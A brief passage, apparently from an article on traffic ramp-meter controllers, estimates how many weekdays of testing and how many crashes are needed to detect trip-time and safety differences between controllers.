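Smaller gains take longer tests to detect. If average trip time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%, researchers would need about 13 weekdays with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11% saving, like the one Mehamlia and colleagues simulated. A 5% saving would take about 63 weekdays with each, or half a year in total. Detecting a 5% difference in crashes would require more than 6,000 crashes under each controller. At Minnesota's crash rate with the meters on, that would take over two years with each controller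 across the whole region.
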